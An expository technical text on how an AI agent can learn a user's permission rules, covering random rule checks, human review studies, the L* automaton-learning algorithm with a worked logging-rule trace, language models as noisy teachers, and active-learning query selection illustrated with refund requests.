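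But the agent may check several rules, and each check is another chance for a bad rule to slip through. It can allow a risk of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th, so that the total never exceeds δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for q gives the number of cases for the i-th check:

q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the first check takes 20 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 73.8, or 74 cases. The second takes 88 and the third 102.

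A check ends as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the early ones are often short. If the user would allow 30% of all files to be deleted, the rule "delete nothing" fails after about three files on average. The third and last check has to run through all 102 files. At 11 seconds a file, the time the nurses took on a random sentence, that takes about 19 minutes, compared with a few minutes for the rest of the trace. The number of files grows in proportion to 1/ε, so reducing the permitted error ε to 1% would raise the third check to 508 files.

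The deletion agent could reasonably skip the final check. Since its rule errs only by making it ask unnecessarily, it can start work, ask about every file the rule doesn't cover, and treat each yes as a new counterexample to shrink. Random checks matter more when a rule may permit too much. Even this agent's rule can do so if the user cares about something the agent doesn't record, such as whether a court case requires the office to keep the file. A random check is likely to reveal the problem if such files are common, but not if they make up only one in a thousand.

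### What people catch when they review a rule

Experiments support Angluin's doubts about asking people to certify a rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people formal rules for the robots on one team in a game of capture the flag. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They tended to call rules good, so they usually recognized the valid rules but usually missed the ones that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no measurable difference.

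People also struggle with rules that organizations use every day. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a study in which 41 software engineers and graduate students reviewed policies that control access to cloud storage. After reading the text of a policy, 25 of them correctly listed everything it exposed. They then compared two policies that differed in wording but had the same effect. Only 18 saw that the second policy granted no new access, and only 16 saw that it removed none.

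The same people did far better with a summary of what each policy allowed. A program calculated the exact set of accessible files, and a language model shortened the description. With this summary, all 41 people listed everything that was exposed, 39 answered the first comparison question correctly, and 38 answered the second correctly. They had already seen the policies once, so practice may explain part of the gain.

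No language model had guessed any of those rules from what a user wanted. Prasad, Austen and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They gave participants an English description and several candidate rules, some written by a language model and others altered by hand to contain plausible mistakes. One group read the candidates and chose one. Two other groups judged individual cases for which the candidates gave different results, and the program eliminated candidates based on those judgments. Only one of these two groups could see the candidates. Each of the three groups had 50 people, and the table shows how many reached the right result.

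| Rule | Read the rules | Judged cases, rules visible | Judged cases, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Valid 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

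Judging cases gave better results on every task, although the differences for variable names and firewalls were small enough to be due to chance. Showing users the candidates as well made no significant difference.

The date task is the most direct test of whether people catch errors, because all four candidates were wrong. Only 13 of the 50 people who read the rules noticed this, while 32 chose one of the faulty rules. Of those who judged cases, 35 in one group and 33 in the other eliminated all four. Thirteen of the 50 readers regularly worked with this kind of rule, but none of them got both the date task and the "b" task right.

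In a further experiment with rules about sequences of coloured lights, people who found the right rule by judging cases needed a median of 8, 16 and 14 verdicts for three, seven and nine candidate rules respectively. Four perfect yes-or-no answers could separate nine candidates, but Prasad and colleagues asked for more because people make mistakes. Their program dropped a candidate only after two verdicts against it and accepted one only after four in its favour.

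TiCoder helps programmers check code written by a language model by showing them test cases on which different versions of the code give different results. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 professional developers judged the code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. But *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) notes that if a developer misjudges one test, the tool discards every correct program.

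Sometimes two rules fit the past decisions equally well, and only asking the user can show which is right. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a language model inferred access rules from a log of past decisions. In one run, it recovered eight of the nine true rules exactly. For the ninth, it proposed a broader rule that fit the same 54 approved requests but would also have granted a request that the true rule refused. A reviewer comparing the broader rule with the log would have found nothing wrong with it. The administrator could have shown which rule was right by deciding one request that only the broader rule allowed.

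Reading the rule is still useful, especially for experts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes lawyers correcting a system that turns company policies into checks on contracts. One check tested whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", a deadline the lawyers had not intended. They could see the faulty phrase and fix it without changing the rest of the rule.

Human review can also find mistakes that a formal proof misses. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares the two on 300 programming problems with formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. Fourteen of the specifications were wrong, and human review alone found nine of those errors. In all nine cases, a computer had already correctly proved that a test program matched the specification, but the proof did not show that the specification itself was wrong.

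A user's acceptance of a rule is weak evidence that they checked it. In *IntentLint* (2026), users of a data-analysis tool accepted 86 of the 157 rules that a language model proposed. Some accepted nearly every rule because they thought an extra rule could only add safety. In *VeriPlan* (2025), all twelve participants checked a model's translations of their own planning rules and said that doing so gave them a sense of control. Neither result shows how many faulty rules the participants would have caught.

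An agent can misapply a rule even after the user has understood and confirmed it. Yan tested a language model that decided which software tools fell under plain-language rules such as "never delete anything". The model let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped, and stopped 4% of the tools that the rule did not cover. It judged each tool from its name and description, so the user could have agreed to the rule without learning which tools the model would stop.

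## Learning rules about sequences of actions

Whether the office agent may delete a file depends on facts about that file, but other permissions depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose the manager lets the agent email customers, but once it opens a customer's record, it must log the access before sending any email. An email that would otherwise be allowed is forbidden if the agent has opened a record without logging the access, so the user has to judge whole sequences of actions rather than single actions.

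People often write rules like this for agents. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system that enforces written instructions while an agent runs, lists three common patterns: an action that needs a particular step first, a duty the agent must fulfil before releasing its work, and something the agent must never do. The logging rule follows the first pattern.

There are infinitely many possible sequences, so the agent can't ask about them all. But it needs very little memory to follow the logging rule, and L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, can learn any rule of this kind exactly.

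### A rule with three states

A deterministic finite automaton represents a rule that needs only a limited memory. It has a finite list of states, one of which is the start. For each state and action, it specifies exactly one next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts any sequence that leads from the start to one of them. Here the accepted sequences are the ones the user allows.

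The logging rule needs three states.

| State | After "open" | After "log" | After "email" | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Unlogged | Clear | Clear | yes |
| Unlogged | Unlogged | Clear | Violation | yes |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | no |

Two sequences lead to the same state if, whatever the agent does next, the user would allow both or refuse both. Doing nothing is equivalent to "open, log" but not to "open", because the user allows an email after doing nothing but not after "open". L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, summarized in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), which states that a finite automaton can describe a rule exactly when all sequences fall into a finite number of groups of equivalent sequences. The smallest automaton has one state for each group, so the learner has to find the groups.

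### How L* works

L* records the user's answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, the actions the agent has taken so far, and each column stands for a suffix, a way the agent might continue. Each cell contains the user's answer about the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have identical rows, there is no evidence yet that they lead to different states.

The upper rows of the table are the learner's candidates for states. The lower rows extend each upper row by one action to show where that action leads. *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) gives the original version of the algorithm, in which the table must pass two tests before the learner proposes a rule.

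The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row. If a lower row matches none, an action leads to a state that no upper row represents, so the learner moves that row up and adds its extensions below.

The table is consistent if every pair of matching upper rows still matches when the same action is added to both prefixes. If a pair stops matching, its two prefixes lead to different states, and the learner adds a column for the continuation that separates them.

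Once the table passes both tests, the learner can read an automaton from it. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the lower rows supply the next states. A state is accepting if the user allows its prefix with nothing added. The learner proposes this automaton in an equivalence query. If the user replies with a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part and continues.

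For the logging rule, L* starts with one row and one column, both for the empty sequence.

| Step | What happens | Questions about sequences | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner asks about doing nothing, "open", "log" and "email". All four answers are yes. | 4 | |
| 2 | The table is closed and consistent, with one state. The learner proposes "everything is allowed". The user's counterexample is "open, email". | | 1 |
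| 3 | The learner moves "open" and "open, email" to the upper part and asks about their extensions. | 5 | |
| 4 | The rows for doing nothing and "open" match, but adding an email gives a yes for one and a no for the other. The learner adds a column for "email" and fills it in. | 7 | |
| 5 | The table is closed and consistent, with three states. The learner proposes them and the user says yes. | | 1 |

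The total is 16 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The finished table has 20 cells, but they cover only 17 different sequences, and the counterexample had already settled one of them.

| Prefix | Nothing added | "Email" added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Upper part* | | | |
| (nothing) | yes | yes | Clear |
| open | yes | no | Unlogged |
| open, email | no | no | Violation |
| *Lower part* | | | |
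| log | yes | yes | Clear |
| email | yes | yes | Clear |
| open, open | yes | no | Unlogged |
| open, log | yes | yes | Clear |
| open, email, open | no | no | Violation |
| open, email, log | no | no | Violation |
| open, email, email | no | no | Violation |

Six of the 16 questions are about sequences that begin with "open, email", which the user has already refused. If no later action can make up for a violation, the agent can fill in those six answers itself and ask only the other ten questions. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) builds this shortcut into L#, a newer algorithm that asks about a sequence one action at a time and stops at the first error. But the shortcut assumes that the user treats violations as final. A manager might allow "open, email, log" because she only cares that the access gets logged at some point, and the agent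 would never find that out if it skipped the question.

### How the number of questions grows

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that an improved version of L* needs at most n proposals and at most n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m questions about sequences, where n is the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, k is the number of different actions, and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

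The proof mostly consists of counting cells. In this version no two upper rows ever match, so there are at most n of them, with at most nk extensions. There are also at most n columns, so the table has at most n²(1 + k) cells. Every failed proposal reveals at least one new state, so there are at most n proposals. For the logging rule, with a counterexample of two actions, the limit is 36 + 3 = 39 questions; the trace used 16.

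The last term, n log₂ m, comes from a better way to use counterexamples. The original L* adds every prefix of a counterexample as a row, so a long counterexample makes the table much bigger. According to Reid and Cao, the table can reach (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n cells, a number that grows linearly with m.

The improved version looks for the one place where the proposed automaton goes wrong. It replaces the first few actions of the counterexample with the learner's own prefix for the state they lead to according to the automaton, then asks the user about the result. Replacing no actions leaves the counterexample unchanged, and replacing all of them must give the opposite answer, so the answer changes somewhere in between. Binary search finds that place in about log₂ m questions. The learner then adds one row and one column.

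Suppose the user's counterexample to "everything is allowed" is "log, email, open, email". The original algorithm then needs 26 questions about sequences to learn the logging rule. The improved one includes a question about "open, email", whose answer shows that the first two actions don't matter, and it finishes after 17 questions.

Kruger and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for their version of L#, with a number of questions proportional to kn² + n log₂ m and at most n − 1 failed proposals. The limit still grows with the square of the number of states, which soon makes these methods impractical with a human teacher. For an agent with 20 tools and a ten-state rule, the Oxford limit is at least 2,100 questions. At 30 seconds each, 2,100 questions would take the manager 17 and a half hours.

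The agent can learn with far fewer actions if it knows in advance which sequences lead to errors. Kruger and colleagues tested this on models of components in machines that make computer chips. The largest model had 115 states, and their learner needed 8,368 individual actions to learn it when given a complete and correct description of the sequences that lead to errors. Without that description, the same method found only 73 of the states after a million actions, and ordinary L# found 27.

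### Why the learner needs both kinds of question

Questions about sequences cannot identify the rule by themselves. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many automata are consistent with any finite set of answers. For example, the manager might want the agent to stop after its thousandth email, and no short sequence would reveal that.

A learner that knows the number of states may still need many questions to find the rule. Suppose the user forbids one sequence of ten actions and allows everything else. An automaton with 12 states can describe this rule, but with three possible actions there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences that could be the forbidden one. Asking about one sequence at a time takes 59,048 questions in the worst case. If the learner instead proposes the rule "everything is allowed" and asks for a counterexample, the user will answer with the forbidden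 sequence.

In principle, the learner could find the rule with proposals alone, by proposing every automaton in order of size until the user says yes. But Angluin showed in 1990 that no method using only proposals can do so with a reasonable number of them.

In practice, most of the testing goes into checking proposals. At the 5% settings used for the deletion rule, randomly checking the second proposal takes 88 sequences, compared with 16 to build the table. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, measured a similar imbalance when they used automaton learning on models of real software. With the standard approach, 89.1% of all tests went into checking proposals.

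A learner can do without proposals if it limits the rules it considers. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this with formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after every opening, no email until a log entry". The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It then takes the current best formula and another candidate, finds a sequence that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user about it. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas express the same rule.

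Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules with a simulated user. It found all 36 when it compared all the rivals, even with as many as 5.1 million formulas to choose from. After ten initial sequences, it needed an average of 6.2 more when the sequences could be anything, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a particular environment. The user could also give hints in ordinary language, such as that a delivery should follow every pickup, and correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. The guarantee covers only rules that fit within the size limit. If the user's real rule takes a longer formula, the program may settle on a shorter one that is wrong.

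### Comparing two sequences

Users may find it easier to say which of two sequences is better than to say whether one is acceptable. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) developed a learner that asks both kinds of question. They assume that a user never prefers a forbidden sequence to an allowed one. If the manager prefers "open, log, email" to "open, email, log", the learner can drop every rule that allows the second and forbids the first. It still can't tell whether the manager would allow both sequences, only the first, or neither, so a comparison usually provides less information than a yes-or-no answer about one sequence.

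The main test was a robot task with almost the same structure as the logging rule. A robot that has driven through water must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The robot started with the rules that it must avoid lava and eventually recharge, and it had to learn the rule about drying. A standard version of L* needed two proposals and 11 questions about single sequences.

Shah and colleagues assigned a penalty to each kind of question and let their learner choose which to ask. The learner could use fewer than 11 single-sequence questions, but it then asked more questions in total. Each time they doubled the relative penalty for single-sequence questions, the learner asked an average of 2.03 extra comparison questions for every single-sequence question it avoided.

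Replacing verdicts with comparisons worked much less well for some rules. Shah and colleagues also used seven small languages that are a standard test for automaton learners, and counted each verdict as eight comparisons. For the fifth language, the learner reduced the verdicts from 11.4 to 4.2 on average and asked for 9.1 comparisons, which halved the weighted total. For the fourth, which allows no more than two zeros in a row, it reduced the verdicts from 16.6 to 6.8 but asked for 84.3 comparisons, which raised the weighted total slightly, from 133 to 139.

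In these experiments, a program that knew the correct automaton gave all the answers, rather than a person. In the robot task, it used a randomly generated order of preference in which about one pair in ten had no preferred member. Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people compared things more accurately than they labelled them, but no one has tested whether a manager would rather answer 84 comparisons than ten more direct questions.

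### Language models as teachers

A language model given a description of the task can answer many questions about sequences, which would tire a person. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) tried this on the same task of drying before recharging. They gave Mixtral-8x7B, a small model by today's standards, a written description and asked it whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable. The learner combined Mixtral's answers with two demonstrations of a robot doing the task.

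When asked to write out the whole automaton, the model gave a result that looked random. It did better when asked about one sequence at a time, and better still when it could answer "unsure". Without that option, it often stated in its reasoning that it didn't know and then answered yes or no anyway. The demonstrations still mattered, because even when the description contained all the rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing demonstrations to find a good automaton.

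L* was a poor match for this teacher. It cannot use an "unsure" answer, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had to count "unsure" as a no. L* also asks about every cell in its table, including odd sequences that barely affect the final rule, and each question is another chance for the model to make up an answer. A learner that asked only about sequences on which two small candidate automata disagreed matched or outperformed L* in every condition.

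*LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2024) measures how often a language model answers wrongly and how much damage this does, using 28 automata from exercises in a textbook. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when asked again, so a majority vote over several attempts didn't help.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Automata that L* learned correctly |
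|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 15.6% | 7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% |
| Reasoning, then a second check of that reasoning | 4.4% | 43% |
| Reasoning, with similar earlier examples to compare | 4.7% | 54% |

L* needs every answer to be right, so even a small error rate ruins a large share of the automata. If each of the 16 answers in the logging trace had an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only 49% of the time, and with a 15.6% chance, only 7% of the time. An algorithm that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to get a wrong answer. TTT, a later algorithm that avoids redundant questions, did slightly better than L* with every kind of prompt.

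Chen and colleagues also developed a way to repair the model's answers afterwards. When a counterexample contradicts an answer, their program fits an automaton to a sample of the counterexamples and earlier answers, then uses it to correct the rest. In a separate comparison with step-by-step reasoning, L* learned 29% of the automata and the repair method learned all of them. But a program produced every counterexample by comparing the proposal with the true automaton, so the counterexamples were always correct. An office trying to learn a rule would not have the true automaton, so the manager would have to supply the counterexamples, and the language model would only save them from answering the easier questions.

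### How one wrong answer adds a state

Suppose that in step 3 of the trace, the user carelessly refuses "open, log". They later allow "open, log, email", so the row for "open, log" becomes a no followed by a yes. No upper row matches this, so L* adds a fourth state, asks five more questions about it, and proposes an automaton in which the agent is not allowed to stop after logging an access but is allowed to send an email or log the access again.

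This state exists only because of the mistake, and the user's corrections can add more. If the user objects that "open, open, log" is fine, L* has to treat the earlier answer about "open, log" as correct, so it searches for a difference between opening one record and opening two, and splits another state. It can end up with six states, three of which exist only to make "open, log" the sole exception. By then the only counterexample left is "open, log" itself. When the user gives it, L* has two opposite answers to the same question and no procedure for withdrawing either.

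Ferreira and colleagues solve this by storing the answers outside the learner. A separate program, the Reviser, keeps every observation in a tree and uses it to answer the learner's questions, querying the real system only when the tree has no answer. When a new observation contradicts an old one, the Reviser keeps either the more recent or the more frequent and restarts the learner. The learner then asks all its questions again, but the Reviser can answer most of them from the tree. In the example, correcting "open, log" to a yes would let L* rebuild the three-state automaton without asking the user about any sequence twice.

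Experiments on 36 models of real systems, with between 4 and 66 states, compared the conflict-aware method with the standard approach, which repeats each question several times and takes a majority vote. Across all the experiments, the conflict-aware method found the correct automaton 95.5% of the time and the standard approach 79.5%. The noise in these tests was random, so asking again often gave a different answer and exposed the error. If a user or language model makes the same mistake every time, its answers produce no conflict to expose the error.

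An agent can find some persistent errors by checking whether the answers are consistent. If later actions can't undo a violation, a user who refuses "open, log" but allows "open, log, email" has contradicted themselves. The agent would detect this after the second answer, before it built any spurious state, and could ask about both sequences again.

Mistaken approvals are harder to find. Suppose the user wrongly allows "open, open, email". The row for "open, open" then matches the row for doing nothing, so L* builds an automaton in which opening a second record cancels the duty to log the first. The automaton still has three states, and none of the answers conflict. The agent will send emails it should not, unless the user notices the error when the agent proposes the rule or a later check happens to include such a sequence.

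### Starting from a written procedure

Many offices already have a manual that covers such rules, and a language model can translate it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that use software tools, with examples such as booking business trips. One model translates the manual into temporal logic. A second writes test sequences and labels each one as compliant or not, and an ordinary program checks the labels against the translation. The models revise the translation or the labels until the two agree or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

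The system then turns the formulas into a graph similar to the automaton above, with a violation state that the agent cannot leave. At each point, it marks the actions that would lead to a violation and those that would bring the task closer to completion. For an agent in the unlogged state, the system would block the email and advise logging the access first. In tests on eight kinds of task, agents followed the procedures better with this protection than without it, and small open models with it did better than commercial models without it.

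However, no user labels the test sequences. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models is only some evidence that the translation is correct. Both models work from the same manual, so neither can be used to determine what its author meant where the text is ambiguous. The manager's verdict would be most useful on the sequences affected by that ambiguity.

A translated manual could also reduce the number of interactions a learner needs, provided the learner doesn't treat the manual as always correct. Kruger and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write automata from the public specification of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Using these automata as hints made little difference to the number of interactions. The researchers' handwritten automata, which never ruled out a valid sequence, always reduced it. But when the learner treated every sequence that an automaton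 ruled out as an error, one kind of faulty automaton led to a wrong model in 56% of runs, and another kind did so in 87%.

The logging rule is ambiguous about whether a single log entry can cover two openings. L* never queried "open, open, log, email". It inferred that the user allows this sequence because the rows for "open" and "open, open" matched. If the manager wants one entry for every opening, the agent has to count the openings it has not yet logged, which no finite automaton can do if that number has no limit.

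If the manager wants one entry for every customer, a finite automaton can represent the rule, but it will be large. With ten customers, it needs a state for each of the 1,024 combinations of unlogged records, plus one for violations. Anand and colleagues avoid this growth by tracking each case separately, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't count as a check for Toronto to Montreal. The office agent could likewise keep a copy of the three-state automaton for each customer and send an email only when every copy allows it. If the manager treats all customers alike, the agent would need to learn the rule only once, with the same 16 questions.

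## Choosing real cases near the current boundary

L* generates the sequences it asks about. A refund agent often has real cases instead, such as last quarter's requests, and has to decide which one to show the manager next. If every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no for each request, the agent can pick the request that splits the hypotheses most evenly. But managers are not perfectly consistent, so a realistic hypothesis gives only a probability that the manager will allow a refund. Selection rules that agree when the predictions are definite can then pick different requests.

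### Six selection rules

Let P(y) be the agent's probability that the manager will give answer y about a request, averaged over the hypotheses and weighted by how likely each one is. The entropy of P, H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measures the agent's uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 if the agent considers both answers equally likely and 0 if the agent is certain.

| Rule | Which case the learner asks about |
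|---|---|
| Least confidence | The largest 1 − P(most likely answer) |
| Margin | The smallest P(most likely answer) − P(second most likely answer) |
| Entropy | The largest H(P) |
| Committee disagreement | The largest H(V), where V(y) is the share of the vote for answer y |
| Version-space disagreement | Any case on which two remaining hypotheses give different verdicts |
| Expected information gain | The largest H(P) − Σ w(h) H(P_h), where w(h) is the probability of hypothesis h and P_h is its own prediction |

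The first three rules are forms of uncertainty sampling and use only the averaged probabilities. With two possible answers they always agree, because each picks the request whose probabilities are closest to 50%. They can disagree if the manager has a third option, such as offering store credit. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for one request, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. Margin picks the first request, while least confidence and entropy pick the second.

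The next two rules compare how the hypotheses classify each case. The first uses a committee, usually a few models trained on the same labels, and even two or three can be enough. The second is version-space disagreement, which Cohn and colleagues used. It doesn't rank the cases that qualify.

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) rewrites this as the formula in the table. The score is high when the agent is unsure what the answer will be, but each hypothesis clearly predicts one, because the hypotheses predict different answers. The method is known as BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

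### Four refund requests under three hypotheses

Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about what the manager mainly goes by: the price (probability 40%), how worn the item is (30%), or how long ago the customer bought it (30%). The table gives the probability that the manager would allow each of four requests.

| Request | If price matters | If wear matters | If date matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
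| Coat: $400, lightly worn, bought 30 days ago | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Jacket: $410, barely worn, bought 25 days ago | 40% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Party costume: $60, heavily worn, bought 3 days ago | 95% | 5% | 95% | 68% |
| Kettle: $80, unused, bought 45 days ago | 90% | 90% | 20% | 69% |

For the committee score, each hypothesis votes for the answer it considers more likely, and its vote counts in proportion to its probability.

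| Request | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Committee | Do verdicts differ? | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | **0.49** | **0.02** | **1.00** | 0 | no | 0 |
| Jacket | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.98 | **0.97** | **yes** | 0.06 |
| Costume | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 | **yes** | **0.62** |
| Kettle | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.88 | **yes** | 0.35 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the coat, the committee picks the jacket, and information gain picks the costume. For the costume, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.904 bits, but each hypothesis gives its own answer a 95% probability, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.286 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.618 bits. If the manager refuses the costume, the probability that wear matters rises from 30% to 89%, and if they allow it, the probability falls to 2%. The committee picks the jacket because it counts low-confidence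 votes the same as high-confidence ones.

### Ambiguous cases

The manager's answer about the coat doesn't help the agent choose between the three hypotheses, because all three gave that answer the same probability. The next coat of that kind therefore gets the same score as the first. If the pool contains 30 of them, an agent using uncertainty sampling asks about all 30 before it reaches the jacket. At 30 seconds each, that takes 15 minutes.

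The agent is unsure about the costume because it lacks data, and about the coat because the manager could decide either way. Khorasani and colleagues could separate these two kinds of uncertainty exactly in their artificial images. With the same number of labels, choosing images only by the uncertainty due to missing knowledge improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by entropy.

Learners that have to estimate the difference haven't shown the same advantage. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, compares many methods on two tabular datasets and one set of photographs. On the tabular data, scores for total uncertainty consistently beat scores for missing knowledge alone. The paper suggests that ambiguity tends to be high near the boundary, so ambiguous cases show the learner where to look. The estimates of missing knowledge may also just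 be poor.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, distinguish uncertainty about the strength of a preference from uncertainty about its direction. Their learner predicts which of two language model responses people prefer. It may have only a rough estimate of how strong a preference is and still be sure of its direction, so asking about that pair helps little. Asking helps more when the estimate is more precise but the direction is still in doubt. Both of their selection methods favour such near-ties and outperformed existing methods on real preference data.

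But near-ties take many answers to settle. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, halving the distance from an exact tie requires about four times as many labels. Establishing that the manager allows coats 51% of the time rather than 50% would take nearly 10,000 independent answers, and an agent that then paid for every coat would still go against the manager's verdict 49% of the time. Zhu proposes letting the learner abstain on such cases for a small fixed penalty. Zhu's algorithm then keeps the exponential saving in labels without assuming low noise near the boundary. For the refund agent, abstaining means leaving these coats to the manager permanently.

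### Outliers

The costume has the highest information gain, but few customers return costumes. Uncertainty sampling can also select unusual cases, since a request can lie on the boundary and resemble nothing else in the pool.

A common remedy is to multiply a request's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. If that similarity is 0.1 for the costume and 0.6 for the kettle, the weighted scores are 0.06 and 0.21, and the agent asks about the kettle. The designer can raise the similarity to a power to adjust its influence.

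*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) traces the problem to BALD's goal of learning about the model's parameters. The model's purpose is prediction, so the learner should consider which cases the model will have to judge. One direct way is to retrain the model on each possible answer to each question and estimate how many errors would remain across the pool. With 500 requests and two possible answers to each, the model must be retrained 1,000 times before asking each question. This is easy with three written-out hypotheses but often impractical with a large model.

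### Asking several questions at once

The manager may prefer to review ten requests together, and a large model may take too long to retrain after every answer. If a batch is made up of the cases with the highest individual scores, those cases may be near-copies of each other.

Suppose two customers return identical costumes after the same party. Each costume scores 0.62 and the kettle scores 0.35, so adding the scores favours the two costumes over a costume and the kettle, by 1.24 to 0.97. But the answer about the second costume would mostly repeat the answer about the first. *BatchBALD* (2019) avoids counting this overlap twice by calculating the information in the whole set of answers together. By that measure, a costume and the kettle provide more information (0.91 bits) than the two costumes (0.77 bits).

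### Choosing the first cases

None of these rules works well before the learner has a rough boundary, because its first predictions are mostly arbitrary. The learner can start with typical cases from different parts of the pool. TypiClust, for example, groups similar cases and takes a typical one from each group. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tests it on ten language tasks, using language models to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When these representations were good, starting with TypiClust gave a clear advantage over a random start in the early rounds.

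The refund agent could group last quarter's requests by their descriptions and ask about one from each group. If refusals are rare, it will still need the manager to name a few.

### When informative questions derail the learner

So far the agent has started with a written list of hypotheses. A language model can instead propose hypotheses as it goes, which allows far more kinds of rule. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, found that the most informative questions can be a poor choice when a model does this.

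Their learner had to discover a hidden rule about the whole numbers from 0 to 100 by asking whether particular numbers fit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules as short Python programs, and the learner discarded any that failed to run or contradicted an answer. It gave more weight to simple programs and to those that accept few numbers. When too few programs remained, it prompted Gemini for more.

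Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways to choose the next number. The first maximized expected information gain by choosing the number that split the weighted programs most evenly, since each program gives a definite yes or no. The second was a confirming strategy, which picked a number that the current best program accepted. The third chose at random. The table shows how many questions each took, with a dash for runs that did not finish within 50 questions.

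| Hidden rule | Confirming | Most informative | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Odd numbers | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 31 | 17 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | – | 8 | 13 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Last digit is 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Digits add up to less than 8 | – | 43 | – |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | – | 31 | 41 |
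| One less than a prime | – | – | – |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | – | – | – |

Confirming questions beat informative ones on the four easiest rules and lost on every other rule that either method solved. The rule "multiples of 3 or 7" shows why they lost. If the learner's best guess is "multiples of 3", every number that fits the guess also fits the hidden rule. A learner who asked only about such numbers would always hear yes and never find out that multiples of 7 also fit.

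Chari and Pattanaik attribute the failures on the easy rules to a mismatch between the questions and the model that proposes the programs. An informative question eliminates many programs at once, so the model has to propose replacements that fit an unusual set of answers. It then tends to write programs that don't work or are too specific. Confirming questions produce more ordinary data, for which the model can still suggest sensible rules.

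The published trace for multiples of 4 suggests another cause. The learner initially favoured the right rule, then asked about 64 and 32. After getting a yes for both, it became fully confident that the rule was "powers of 2". The range contains 26 multiples of 4 but only seven powers of 2, so after two yeses, the preference for programs that accept few numbers multiplies the odds in favour of powers of 2 by about 14. That preference makes sense if someone draws examples at random from the concept. But the learner chose 64 and 32 itself, and both rules predicted a yes, so the answers gave no reason to favour either rule.

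Once nearly all the weight is on one program, no question has much expected information. The learner then asked about 22 and 77, which changed nothing, and recovered only when it asked about 36.

The trace also casts doubt on the counts. A run was supposed to end when the learner was at least 95% confident in one program. The informative run should therefore have stopped after two answers, having settled on the wrong rule, and the confirming run should have stopped after one answer, having settled on the right rule.

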